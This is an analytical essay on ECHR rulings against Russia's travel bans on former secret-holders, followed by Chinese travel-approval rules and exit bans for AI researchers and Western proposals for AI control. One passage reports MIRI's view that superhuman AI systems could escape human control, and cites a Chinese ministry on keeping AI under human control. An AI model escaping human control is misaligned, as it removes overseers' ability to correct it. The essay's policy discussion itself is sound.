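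In *Berkovich*, Russia cited *Kwiatkowska v. Italy* (2000), in which a woman had waived some of her procedural rights in a murder case. In *Hermi v. Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights cited *Kwiatkowska* for the principle that people may waive fair-trial guarantees of their own free will, but added that the waiver must be unequivocal and come with safeguards. The precedent therefore did not help Russia much, because it still had to show that the applicants' consent met those conditions.

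Other rights are harder to give up. A person who surrenders to the authorities and agrees to detention can still complain that the detention was unlawful, because the Court considers liberty too important to lose by consent alone. It has also refused to accept that prisoners could waive their right to adequate conditions. The Court has not said exactly how hard it is to waive the right to leave a country.

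The closest precedent on employment contracts that the Court cited in *Berkovich* concerned trade unions. In *Sørensen and Rasmussen v. Denmark* (2006, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), two men objected to having to join a particular union to get or keep a job. Denmark argued that Mr Sørensen, a holiday relief worker, had known about the condition when he took the job. The Court held that someone who accepts a job despite opposing such a condition does not give up the right to stay out of the union, and that knowing about the condition beforehand is only one of the circumstances to consider.

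### The two steps in *Berkovich*

The European Court of Human Rights' first answer to Russia's consent argument, in paragraph 97 of the judgment, was that the alleged waiver was "neither unambiguous nor fully consensual". The applicants had no influence over the terms, their continued employment depended on keeping their clearance, and nobody compensated them for the ban after they left their jobs. As an example of the pressure on them, the Court cited Mr Samasadkin's contract, under which he would have lost his access to secrets, and with it his job, if he or a family member had begun applying to live abroad.

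This part of the answer is convincing as applied to most of the applicants. Russian law required everyone with access to state secrets to consent to restrictions, and the applicants said that the travel ban affected hundreds of thousands of people. It is hard to call a signature an agreement when the state demands it from that many people and will not change the wording. Mr Berkovich's clearer form weakens the finding of ambiguity in his case, but he does not appear to have had any more say over its terms.

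In its second and more important step, the Court said that the waiver could not "in any event" change its finding that the ban was unrelated to its aim. Even fully valid consent would therefore not have justified Russia's ban, since signing a waiver does not stop someone from emailing a secret.

In a criminal case, a valid waiver of a right usually defeats a later complaint that the right was denied. For example, if a suspect has properly given up the right to a lawyer, the lawyer's absence gives no reason to doubt that the trial was fair. The Court did not explain why the right to leave should be different. One possible explanation is that Protocol No. 4 allows the state to restrict that right only if this is necessary for one of the listed purposes, and an employee's consent is not on the list.

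Another reason may be that a travel clause binds a person for years in advance. A suspect who has given up the right to a lawyer can usually change their mind, and the Court has held that the waiver no longer counts once the suspect explicitly asks for a lawyer. The Court has not applied that rule to travel. If it did, an employee's consent would end as soon as they applied for a passport, and no travel clause could work as a waiver.

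Someone who values freedom of contract could object that the second step is paternalistic, because people who are free to leave should also be free to sell a promise to stay. But the state can enforce such a promise without taking people's passports. It could stop paying someone who leaves, or demand some of the money back, and the person could then decide whether the trip was worth the money.

### Why military status made no difference

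Ten of the twelve applicants had been in military service, counting the FSB officers, whose service had military status. The other two, Mr Bartik and Mr Berkovich, were civilians. Russia relied on the applicants' military service in both *Soltysyak* and *Berkovich*. In *Soltysyak* it cited a test that the Court uses to decide when civil servants can claim the right to a fair trial under Article 6. In *Berkovich* it argued by analogy with the Convention's ban on forced labour, which does not cover military service.

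Both arguments fail on the text. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the civil-service test concerns only Article 6. Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 gives the right to leave to "everyone" and makes no special provision for the armed forces, unlike Article 4 of the Convention, on forced labour, and Article 11, on freedom of assembly and association.

The Court sometimes lets states restrict soldiers' rights more than civilians'. *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2012), also on lagen.nu, reviews these cases. Soldiers have had to accept disciplinary detention, limits on religious conduct and a stricter duty of discretion, partly because they chose a military career. But the Court says the Convention "does not stop at the gates of army barracks". Mr Markin, a radio intelligence operator, wanted the three years of parental leave that Russia gave to women in the army but not to men. Russia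 argued that he had accepted limits on his rights by signing up. He replied that his contract was a one-page standard form that did not mention parental leave. The Court ruled for him. It rejected Russia's claim that such leave would weaken the army, because the government had no study or relevant statistics to support it.

The Russian judge, Anatoly Kovler, sided with the government when a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights first decided the Markin case in 2010, partly because Mr Markin had freely chosen a military career and signed a contract. Yet a few months later he joined the unanimous ruling for Mr Soltysyak, who had also been an officer and had signed a clause that dealt much more directly with the right in dispute. The two votes are compatible, because a judge can believe that soldiers accept more limits than civilians and still find that a particular limit achieves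 nothing.

The ten men had also left the service by the time Russia refused them passports. Military discipline exists so that an army can function. That might justify controlling a serving officer's holidays, but it is a much weaker reason for controlling a retired officer's holidays. The Court did not rely on this difference, though it makes the result easier to accept.

### A researcher who negotiates her own clause

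The Court's first step depends on how badly Russia treated its employees, so it would not apply to every contract. Suppose France runs a secret project to build an advanced AI model and wants to hire a leading researcher. She has good offers from two other employers and a lawyer to negotiate for her. She agrees not to leave France for two years after her last access to the project, and the state will pay her full salary throughout. The law allows such clauses and lets the authorities enforce them by withholding travel documents.

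Most of the objections from *Berkovich* disappear:

| The Court's objection | The researcher's contract |
|---|---|
| Employees had no influence on the terms | She negotiated them with a lawyer's help |
| Continued employment depended on clearance | She had other good offers before she signed |
| The pay rise was for handling secrets | The contract pays her for staying in France |
| Payment stopped when the job ended | It continues until the ban ends |

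She also couldn't complain, as the applicants did, that the ban's duration was unstated, because she knows it will last two years. Even *Sørensen and Rasmussen* helps her less than it would have helped Mr Soltysyak. In that case the Court was protecting people who took a job despite opposing its conditions, whereas she bargained over hers. Three judges disagreed with the majority because they thought the two men had clearly been under different amounts of pressure. Judges who think that way would probably see little compulsion in the researcher's case.

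Her bargaining power might still not help her avoid the ban. If the law required every advanced AI project in France to use the same clause, she could negotiate her salary but could avoid the ban only by changing her field or emigrating. Mr Rasmussen, a gardener, made a similar point about his own work. Denmark estimated that closed-shop agreements covered less than 53 per cent of jobs in gardening and horticulture, but he said they covered about four out of five jobs he could do.

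The Court makes a similar distinction when people agree to arbitration instead of going to court. According to a case-law summary by the law firm Aceris Law, people can waive some fair-trial rights if they choose arbitration freely, but not if refusing would have serious consequences, as it can in professional sport. A researcher with two other offers from employers that do not restrict travel is much freer to refuse than an athlete who must accept arbitration or stop competing.

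She also cannot foresee everything that might happen in two years. If her father in Montreal falls seriously ill in the eighth month, her signature is weak evidence that she agreed to stay away from him. A careful contract would provide for this, but a court would still have to consider her circumstances at the time she asks to travel.

Even if her consent fully satisfies the first step, France must still show how keeping her in the country protects the project. If the danger is that she will pass on a fact or a short insight, the ban is as useless as Russia's, because she can do that from Paris. The threat of losing her salary if she breaks her duty of secrecy probably protects the secret better than the ban does. France could keep paying her on that condition and let her travel.

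Her consent would matter more if the restriction were really connected to the danger, for example if she had agreed not to work for a foreign AI developer for two years. The Court would then have to weigh the burden on her, which is lighter if she understood it, negotiated it and was paid for it than if her employer imposed it. The Court took this approach to religious freedom at work in *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), which it also cited in *Berkovich*. It held that an employee's ability to change jobs does not remove the interference with that freedom, but counts when the Court decides whether a restriction is proportionate. The researcher's signature could therefore help France win a close case about a foreign job, but it would not justify stopping her from taking a holiday abroad.

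## The common European standard and Russia's refusal to meet it

In *Berkovich*, the Court found that Russia was the only one of the Council of Europe's 47 members that still stopped people who knew state secrets from taking private trips abroad. This weakened Russia's remaining defence, which was that other countries restrict the same people. If many democracies did so, it would be harder to call the ban unnecessary in a democratic society.

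### Why other states' practice mattered

The founding members of the Council of Europe never had such a ban. Estonia, Georgia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland inherited one from communist rule and repealed it as they became democracies. Azerbaijan was the last to follow, in December 2005.

In *Soltysyak*, the European Court of Human Rights said that when European states share a standard and one of them fails to meet it, the Court may take that into account in interpreting the Convention. Russia therefore needed a "particularly compelling justification" for keeping its ban. The Court also noted that Russia had ratified Protocol No. 4 without a reservation, which is a statement that a state can make when joining a treaty to exempt an existing law.

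The Court did not say why other states' practices should count against Russia. The best reason is that they are evidence of whether a travel ban is necessary. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons and protect their secrets without a ban, though those secrets are presumably at least as sensitive as Mr Soltysyak's launch data. Estonia and Poland provide even better evidence, because they repealed their bans and did not bring them back. However, the Court did not check whether more secrets leaked after the repeals, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

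Counting states also has weaknesses. San Marino's practice counts as much as France's, although it has far fewer secrets to protect. The Court included all 47 members, even the four that Protocol No. 4 does not bind. A state with unusual enemies may also need rules that other states don't. The Court's approach handles this last problem fairly well because it lets such a state explain why its situation is different.

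The timing was a little unfair to Russia, because Azerbaijan still had a similar law throughout Mr Bartik's ban and during the first part of Mr Soltysyak's. The Court described the situation at the time of its judgments and did not ask whether Russia had been the only country with such a law when it refused the passports. This probably made no difference, because in both cases the judges had already found that the ban did not protect the secrets. The demand for a particularly compelling justification, which does not appear in *Bartik*, raised a standard that Russia had already failed to meet.

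### Russia's claim about secret rules

In *Berkovich*, the Russian government admitted to the European Court of Human Rights that most member states' laws did not openly restrict travel by people who knew secrets. But it alleged that many of those states controlled such people through "a secret system of measures". It claimed, for example, that the Greek foreign and defence ministries followed "secret internal regulations" when they refused to let employees go abroad. Russia also cited the laws of Azerbaijan and Belarus and the Dutch list of forbidden destinations.

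The Court replied that Azerbaijan no longer had its ban and that Belarus was not a member of the Council of Europe. It did not specifically answer the claim about Greece.

That claim would not have helped Russia much even if true. It concerned people who still worked for the ministries, but the applicants had left their jobs. A secret regulation is also a poor basis for a legal standard, because the Convention requires that people can find the rules that restrict them.

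Russia did have a point about the Court's method, because a survey of laws can miss what employers demand of their staff. The United States requires people with a security clearance to get approval for private trips, and some European ministries may have similar rules that few outsiders know about. A ban on former employees is harder to hide, since the state needs a law to refuse them passports or stop them at the border. The common standard is therefore well established for people who have left secret work but much less certain for those who still do it.

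### The emigration gap

The standard also has a gap that the Court noticed but did not discuss. At the time of the *Soltysyak* judgment, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still temporarily restricted permanent emigration by people who had had access to state secrets, although Azerbaijan no longer restricted their private trips. The survey in *Berkovich* does not mention emigration.

Under such a rule, Mr Bartik could probably have visited his sick father in Germany in 1997, but could not have moved to the United States until the restriction ended. This is a much lighter burden for most people, though a heavier one for somebody whose family has already left. The rule is also easy to evade, because a person can leave on holiday and stay abroad. A state that allows holidays must therefore trust people to come back or punish them if they do not.

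An emigration limit still interferes with the right to leave, which covers moving abroad as well as travelling. The Court could argue that such limits also depart from common practice, since only three of 47 states had them. But that argument is weaker against three states than against one, and an emigration limit is better suited than Russia's ban to stopping people from selling secrets where prosecutors can't reach them. The Court has not ruled on such a limit, and what it said in the three cases does not settle whether one would be lawful.

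### What Russia promised in 1996

On 25 January 1996, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, adopted Opinion No. 193 on Russia's request for membership. According to point xv, Russia intended to stop, "with immediate effect", restricting foreign travel by people who knew state secrets, except for restrictions "generally accepted" in the member states. Russia joined on 28 February and in August passed the exit law that contains the ban.

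More than twenty years later, Russia and the applicants in *Berkovich* still disagreed about what the promise meant. The government argued that it had not agreed to a full repeal, especially since no document listed the "generally accepted" restrictions. It said Russia had to balance its international commitments against its constitution, sovereignty and security, and might gradually repeal the restrictions later. The applicants replied that the promise was a condition of membership, and that under the law of treaties a state cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking its commitments.

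The exception is vague, as Russia argued, but "generally accepted" must refer to what the member states actually do, and no other member had a ban like Russia's by the time of the rulings. The exception was more plausibly meant to cover measures such as a limit on travel to war zones, which the Court was willing to treat as a reasonable precaution. Russia's talk of gradual repeal is also hard to reconcile with "immediate effect".

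No other state made this promise, but the judgments do not support the argument that the rulings therefore apply only to Russia. In *Bartik*, the European Court of Human Rights first found that the ban did not protect the secrets, then used the promise mainly as evidence that the Assembly considered such a ban incompatible with membership. In *Soltysyak*, the promise was one of several reasons for demanding a particularly compelling justification. In *Berkovich*, the Court repeated that demand on the basis of European practice alone.

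So France could not defend a similar ban by saying it never made the reforms Russia promised a commitment of its own. It would avoid only the criticism that it had broken a promise. It would still have to show how the ban protects secrets, and the ban would depart from the practice of every other member.

### Copies of the judgments, but no new law

A state that loses in Strasbourg must compensate the applicant and prevent similar violations. Russia paid the applicants but did not repeal the ban. In March 2012 it told the Committee of Ministers that it had sent copies of *Soltysyak* to courts, ministries, prosecutors and migration officials, had published extracts in legal databases, and was considering further measures.

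In June 2011 an official commission set up a working group on the travel restrictions. The group drafted two federal laws, a presidential decree and two government resolutions. In 2018 the Russian government told the Court that these drafts were awaiting approval. The Court found no sign of any follow-up and noted that the two statutes still contained the same restriction.

The Court therefore went further in *Berkovich* than in the earlier cases. It held that Russia's long failure to keep its promise and carry out the two judgments was "at variance with" Article 46 of the Convention, which obliges states to comply with rulings against them. But it left the Committee of Ministers to address what Russia should change. This was a cautious response to more than eleven years of inaction since *Bartik*, though a more detailed order would probably not have persuaded a government that had ignored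 the first two judgments.

The Committee of Ministers' *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165* (2019) closed the *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* cases because both men had received their compensation and neither was still under a ban. The Committee continued to examine the law itself as part of *Berkovich*.

In October 2019, Russia sent the Committee an action plan (Russian Federation, 2019). By then it had paid the eight men who had claimed compensation and again distributed copies of the judgment, and all ten applicants had valid passports. The plan also described recommendations that officials had received in December 2012, after the Constitutional Court's judgment 14-P. Under these, officials were to consider how important the information was, the person's character, the situation at the destination and humanitarian reasons such as a relative's death. The recommendations were a real improvement on paper,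 but the FSB imposed its ban on Mr Burnayev only four months after the commission approved them.

On the statutes themselves, the plan said only that work on possible amendments was "still ongoing".

### Was the commission lifting more bans?

The action plan's main evidence of progress came from another commission, which hears individual petitions against travel bans. The Russian government said it was lifting more and more restrictions, and gave figures for 2017 and 2018. *Russia says it’s fulfilling its obligations as a member of the Council* (2019), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, checked this claim against the commission's reports since 2006.

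| Period | Petitions | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Not given | Not given | 79% |
| 2012 | 325 | 221 | 68% |
| 2017 | 104 | 29 | 28% |
| 2018 | 116 | 40 | 34% |
| January–October 2019 | Not given | Not given | 26% |

The government's figures were correct, but they covered the only two years in the table that showed an improvement. In 2012 the commission lifted more than five times as many bans as in 2018. The falling success rate could mean that officials stopped imposing the weakest bans, rather than that the commission became stricter. That seems unlikely, because Meduza notes that the number of petitions began to fall in 2014, just as reports appeared of new travel restrictions on police and defence staff.

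Russia also said that officials refused only about 0.02 per cent of passports because of state secrets. It issued just over five million passports in 2018, which would mean about 1,000 refusals, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of people the applicants said the ban affected. Both figures could be true, since most people who know they are under a ban presumably do not apply for a passport.

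### New complaints after *Berkovich*

Former officials continued to complain to the Court, which in 2020 asked the Russian government to respond to several new cases. The facts of the first two cases below come from the applicants.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Sedykh v. Russia* (2020) concerns Aleksey Sedykh, a prison officer in Voronezh who retired in October 2018. His department barred him from leaving Russia until one year after his last access to secrets. When he asked it to waive the ban so he could visit his sick uncle in Finland, it extended the ban to five years. Mr Sedykh argued that what he knew about running prisons might interest local criminals but had no value to foreign intelligence. The regional court accepted the word of two security officials that the information justified the ban. The court added that the uncle also had Russian nationality and could come to Russia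 instead.

This last point undermines the ban. If the uncle could visit Voronezh, Mr Sedykh could have told him any secret there.

Oleg Popov, a Moscow police officer, retired in March 2016 and became a lawyer. In 2017 a district police department told him three times that he was free to travel. On 8 May 2018, British immigration officers at Gatwick airport took his passport because Russia had reported it to Interpol as lost or stolen, although he said it had never left his possession. Back in Moscow, he learned that he was banned from travelling, and later that the same police department had first restricted his travel in July 2016. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Popov v. Russia* (2020) also records that he had a heart condition and wanted to continue treatment in Germany. A commission upheld the ban but recommended that the police consider letting him visit a clinic in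 Munich once, which they apparently did not do.

Andrey Baranov had served in the FSB, which kept his passport and barred him from leaving Russia until 2021. The European Court of Human Rights' *Baranov v. Russia* (2020) calls his complaint a follow-up to *Berkovich*. According to its short summary, he lost his job in 2007 but saw secret information in 2016, so one of these dates is probably wrong.

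The Court does not appear to have published a ruling in any of the three cases. It still had 6,642 complaints against Russia pending on 1 July 2026, according to its country profile (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). All three bans have reached their end dates, so a ruling would now bring these men only recognition and perhaps money.

### Russia leaves the Convention

Russia's membership of the Council of Europe ended on 16 March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and it ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022. The European Court of Human Rights still decides complaints about events before 16 September, including the refusals in all three new cases. Someone banned from travelling by Russia today cannot complain to the Court about it.

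Russia must still comply with the older judgments, even though it has left the Council of Europe. In December 2024 the Council wrote to Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, about other cases and reminded him of the "unconditional obligation" to comply with the Court's rulings. The Council has little power to enforce this obligation against a former member.

Meanwhile, Russia had extended its travel restrictions to many people still in state service. *Controlling Russians Through Travel Bans* (Ryzhkov, 2014), an opinion column by a former member of parliament, says that the FSB barred its staff from most foreign travel in 2010, after a Russian intelligence colonel defected to the United States. In April 2014, during the crisis in Ukraine, other agencies told their staff not to visit about 150 countries. Ryzhkov estimates that this affected four million state employees, most of whom knew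 no secrets, counting recommendations as well as orders. Mr Sedykh's prison service, for example, only issued a recommendation, but he later told a court that his right to travel had been unrestricted until then, which suggests he felt bound by it.

Some agencies also began to collect passports. *Tobolich v. Russia*, another European Court of Human Rights case brought by a Moscow police officer, describes a January 2015 directive that restricted foreign travel by all interior ministry staff with access to state secrets. That December, the head of the Moscow police ordered even officers with "confidential" clearance to hand in their travel passports.

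By the time the Court criticised Russia in 2018 for restricting former staff while letting serving staff travel, Russia had already removed much of that inconsistency by restricting serving staff too. The holidays and family visits that the judges cited had taken place years earlier.

These controls still exist. *Rosja coraz bardziej zamyka się na świat*, a summary in the Polish magazine Do Rzeczy of a commentary from September 2026, reports that FSB officers may not travel abroad and that some officials and members of the justice system must hand over their passports or report trips in advance. It does not say which officials each rule covers. It also reports that since 2022 Russia has accused more than 2,000 people of treason, espionage or cooperation with foreign states, including scientists accused of working with foreign researchers and attending international conferences. In *Bartik*,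 the Court relied on people being free to have contact with foreigners, but such contact is becoming dangerous again.

### Could the standard change?

The European Court of Human Rights still uses the state-secrets ban in its 2025 guide as an example of a restriction with no link to its purpose, even though Russia is no longer a member of the Council of Europe. But if the practice of European states created the common standard, a change in that practice could weaken it.

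If ten members of the Council of Europe barred leading AI researchers from private travel abroad, each could fairly say that it was not an outlier as Russia had been, and the Court might no longer demand a particularly compelling justification. In its judgments, the Court did not say how many states would have to depart from a common standard to end it. It does seem to count only members of the Council of Europe, since it dismissed the example of Belarus because Belarus is not a member. By that reasoning, China's restrictions on AI researchers would not count, and neither would American ones if the United States introduced them.

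The ten governments would still have to show that the ban works. If they had all adopted one, that would prove only that they wanted it, or perhaps that they feared the same rival. The Court's main argument against Russia would therefore still apply even if the common standard disappeared.

The first European state to introduce a travel ban for AI researchers would be in the weakest position, because it would be as isolated as Russia was. It could argue that the absence of similar bans elsewhere proves little, because few governments have had to consider one. This argument is fairly good, since Poland's repeal of its old ban is stronger evidence of its position on state secrets than its silence is of its position on AI. The state could also argue, less convincingly, that the standard concerns state secrets, while most AI know-how belongs to companies. But it would be odd if a state could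 restrict people more severely to protect a company's secrets than to protect its own.

Bans could also spread before the Court ruled on any of them. Mr Bartik waited almost seven years for his judgment and Mr Berkovich more than eleven. If several governments imposed bans together during that time, the Court might face an established practice instead of a single outlier. It should then be careful not to treat the number of bans as evidence that they are lawful, because that number would partly reflect how long the Court had taken to examine the first one.

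## Travel limits on AI researchers, in force and proposed

China appears to be the only country that makes leading AI staff at private companies ask the government before they go abroad. It does not seem to have published this requirement, and almost everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. China also has a public rule, State Council Order No. 841, which lets ministries bar people who break technology export rules from leaving the country. Some news reports confuse the two, although they apply to different people and work differently.

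### From advice to approval

The Chinese government has long restricted private travel by senior officials and by state company executives who see confidential information. In 2023 it tightened the limits on civil servants and staff of state-linked companies, according to *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect*, a Reuters story in The Standard. AI engineers at private companies had more freedom. Some had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need permission.

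In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

Bloomberg described a much stricter system in May 2026, in an article The Straits Times also published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Chinese government agencies had begun requiring people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, and had already informed some founders, researchers and executives. Officials chose people by their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the system covered or how senior they had to be.

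In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already notified several people. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone who needed approval. The government planned to add more people over time.

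The approval system very probably exists. Bloomberg reported on it twice, four months apart, citing several unnamed people each time. But the second article does not independently confirm the first, because both came from the same news organisation and relied on unnamed sources. The industry ministry did not reply to Bloomberg's questions either time. Neither article describes a trip that officials refused, so the system could be anything from a formality to a ban in practice.

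### The Manus founders

The authorities have gone further with two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought Manus for US$2 billion. While Chinese officials were investigating the deal, they barred the two men from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg cites. The Chinese government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

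Unlike the approval system, these bans concerned two particular people and one transaction. They also show that the government fears losing a company's staff and technology, a much bigger loss than a secret revealed in conversation. Manus had moved both out of China before an American company bought it. Bloomberg's sources said the approval system was not necessarily a response to Manus, though preventing technology leaks was a central aim.

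The Manus bans came before Order No. 841, so they must have had another legal basis. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already allowed central government departments to stop citizens who might endanger national security and interests from leaving the country. The news reports do not say whether officials used that power here.

### What Order No. 841 provides

Premier Li Qiang signed the order on 22 July 2026. The government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles deal with safety warnings for travellers, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents. The government's English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), does not mention technology.

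The technology rule is in the third paragraph of Article 4. In the full Chinese text that Xinhua released, this article gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving:

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the punishment ends |
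| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's provincial government after officials verify the facts | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
| Breaking export control, technology trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | Not stated |

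The third ground applies only to people who have broken a rule in a way that may endanger security. A professor at China People's Police University made this point in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*. Some summaries describe the ground too broadly. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*, for example, claims that the authorities can bar people for "possessing sensitive technological or industrial knowledge". On paper, the Chinese rule is narrower than Russia's, which applied to people merely because they had seen secrets.

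The two conditions still leave ministries wide discretion. The first ground applies only to people the authorities have already punished, but the third does not require a conviction or even a fine, so a ministry can apparently decide for itself that someone broke the rules. The danger only has to be possible, and the text does not list all the rules it covers.

It also sets no maximum length for a technology ban and does not require a review of the ban. The three-year limit cited in many news reports applies to the other two grounds.

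The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, reported that the order delegates power to county-level police. This is true of some decisions but not of technology bans, which only central departments can impose. A researcher could still face lower-level authorities under Article 3, which lets immigration officers ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check the purpose of a trip, and stop anyone who lies about it. Officers could presumably stop someone who claimed to be going on holiday but had a job interview at a foreign AI company, even if that person had not broken any export rule.

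### Notice and remedies

Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to challenge it. But it does not have to tell them anything if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ministry could easily rely on this exception, since the technology ground is itself about security.

In an article for the newspaper Legal Daily (2026), Lin Yongsheng, who heads the immigration administration's policy and law department, praised the duty to give written reasons but did not mention the exception. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more worried about the exception. He told the Associated Press that people could easily face bans without the "basic procedural protections" in the text (published by ETV Bharat as *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over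 National Security*, 2026).

A person who receives no notice may learn of the ban only at the airport. Even then, border officers must tell them only what the ministry included in its instructions. The order creates no appeal of its own, so the remedies it refers to are probably the usual ones for government decisions in China, asking the authority to reconsider and then suing. Both are hard to use against a decision whose reasons are secret.

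### How the order relates to the approval system

Order No. 841 is not the reason an engineer at DeepSeek needs permission for a holiday abroad. *841 号令深度解读* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, notes that the order adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country. Bloomberg also treats the approval system as separate from the order.

Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's government body for relations with China, argued that the new rules "legalise" border controls that previously had no legal basis. That may be true of some exit bans, but it is not true of the approval system, because Article 4 covers people who have broken a rule, while the staff in Bloomberg's reports need approval because they are valuable.

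The official explanation also concerns lawbreakers. In a question-and-answer piece that Xinhua published with the order, officials from three agencies said some citizens had gone abroad in breach of the rules and illegally transferred technology to foreigners. They gave no examples or numbers. The immigration administration told Global Times that the order would not affect normal tourism, family visits, study or business trips. This is probably true for nearly everyone in China, but it does not reassure the few who need approval under the other system.

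### A longer list of controlled technologies

The reach of Article 4 depends on what the export rules forbid, and China plans to extend those rules. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology and research that is already public would be exempt.

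The draft also covers what people know. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), citing Reuters, it distinguishes foreign customers who merely use a Chinese AI service from foreign companies that receive the models, data or expertise needed to run or copy it. Such transfers to companies would need permission. The Chinese government may approve the list by the end of 2026, and a temporary duty to register some transfers already applies.

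If the final list covers expertise, a researcher who explained a controlled training method to a foreign company without a licence could be breaking export rules, and a ministry could then bar her from leaving. The government could therefore widen the exit ban without changing Order No. 841. The researcher could probably still give a talk abroad about a published paper, but she would have to be careful when answering questions about the parts her company had kept secret.

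### Has China used the technology ground?

No exit ban under the technology ground appears to have become public by mid-October 2026. This is only weak evidence that none had been imposed, since the order had been in force for just a month and the authorities do not always have to tell the person they ban.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Ministries might use the rule mainly against people who smuggle controlled equipment, which its text allows. They might instead use it against engineers with offers from foreign companies, and the text could be stretched to cover many of those cases.

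Experts told Global Times that other countries also restrict travel for security reasons. Australia can refuse or cancel a passport if it reasonably suspects that the holder would harm its security or another country's, and the United States can refuse one if the applicant's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was campaigning abroad to expose the agency's personnel.

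The comparison is fair for Article 4, at least if ministries apply it as the police professor described, but it is a poor defence of the approval system. The American government acted against Agee because of what he was doing abroad, whereas nobody has accused the Alibaba and DeepSeek staff of anything.

### Proposals for strict control of AI

Some people outside China have also proposed much stricter control of the most advanced AI. The best-known American proposal is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that AI companies do far too little to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and predicts that the US government will eventually run the development of superhuman AI as a national project. He expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location.

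His list of security measures includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He does not say whether he means leaving the job, the site or the country, and he does not specify a travel rule's length or approval procedure, so citing him as a supporter of a Russian-style travel ban would be wrong. But people who live on a guarded site under constant monitoring would probably have less freedom than Mr Bartik had in Moscow, whatever the passport rules.

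Aschenbrenner takes the Manhattan Project as his model. At the project's Los Alamos laboratory, the US Army restricted personal travel and censored mail, the kind of complete system that the Strasbourg Court thought might once have made a travel ban work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, still spied for the Soviet Union.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the development of superhuman AI because it expects such systems to escape human control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its technical governance team drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The parties would limit the computing power used to train models, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

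These central provisions restrict what researchers may work on but do not ban foreign travel. This makes sense, because a researcher who moved to another member state would find the same work forbidden there. Travel would matter mainly if she went to a country outside the agreement, which a member state might want to prevent. But travel limits could also hinder the agreement. Each government would want to know what the other side's experts were doing, and this would be harder to learn if those experts could not attend meetings abroad or talk freely to inspectors.

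### The case for travel limits

The best argument for limiting AI researchers' travel is that they might stay abroad and take their skills to a foreign competitor. An approval system can target this risk more precisely than a blanket ban, because officials can let researchers visit their parents but stop them from moving to a rival company. It is unknown whether Chinese officials make that distinction.

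A foreign intelligence service might try to recruit a researcher on a trip abroad, though, as with the Russian officers, nobody has published evidence of how much travel affects that risk. Limits might also deter people who are undecided about leaking secrets. Dylan Loh, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told AFP that the new exit rules "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas.

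Safety is another argument for these restrictions, separate from the wish to stay ahead. China's commerce ministry defends its draft export list partly by saying that terrorists or other malicious groups could use advanced AI to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. A government that believes this has a reason to keep the relevant experts away from reckless developers, but much less reason to stop them from joining a careful one, even a competitor. A government that restricts travel to every country equally is probably thinking more about its lead than about safety.

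### The case against them

Travel limits may keep current AI experts in China but drive away some future ones, because they make the work less attractive. Bloomberg has warned that Chinese companies may find it harder to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. Since the restrictions apply once people become important, a talented graduate in Shanghai who wants to keep her options open has a good reason to leave before the government notices her. A Chinese researcher in California has a similar reason not to return.

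Nobody has published figures on whether this is happening, and the effect might be small. Salaries, interesting work and foreign visa rules also influence where people live, and many engineers in China never planned to leave. But extending the limits to families makes them more burdensome, and some founders who would accept limits on their own holidays might not accept that their daughter needs permission to visit a friend in Tokyo.

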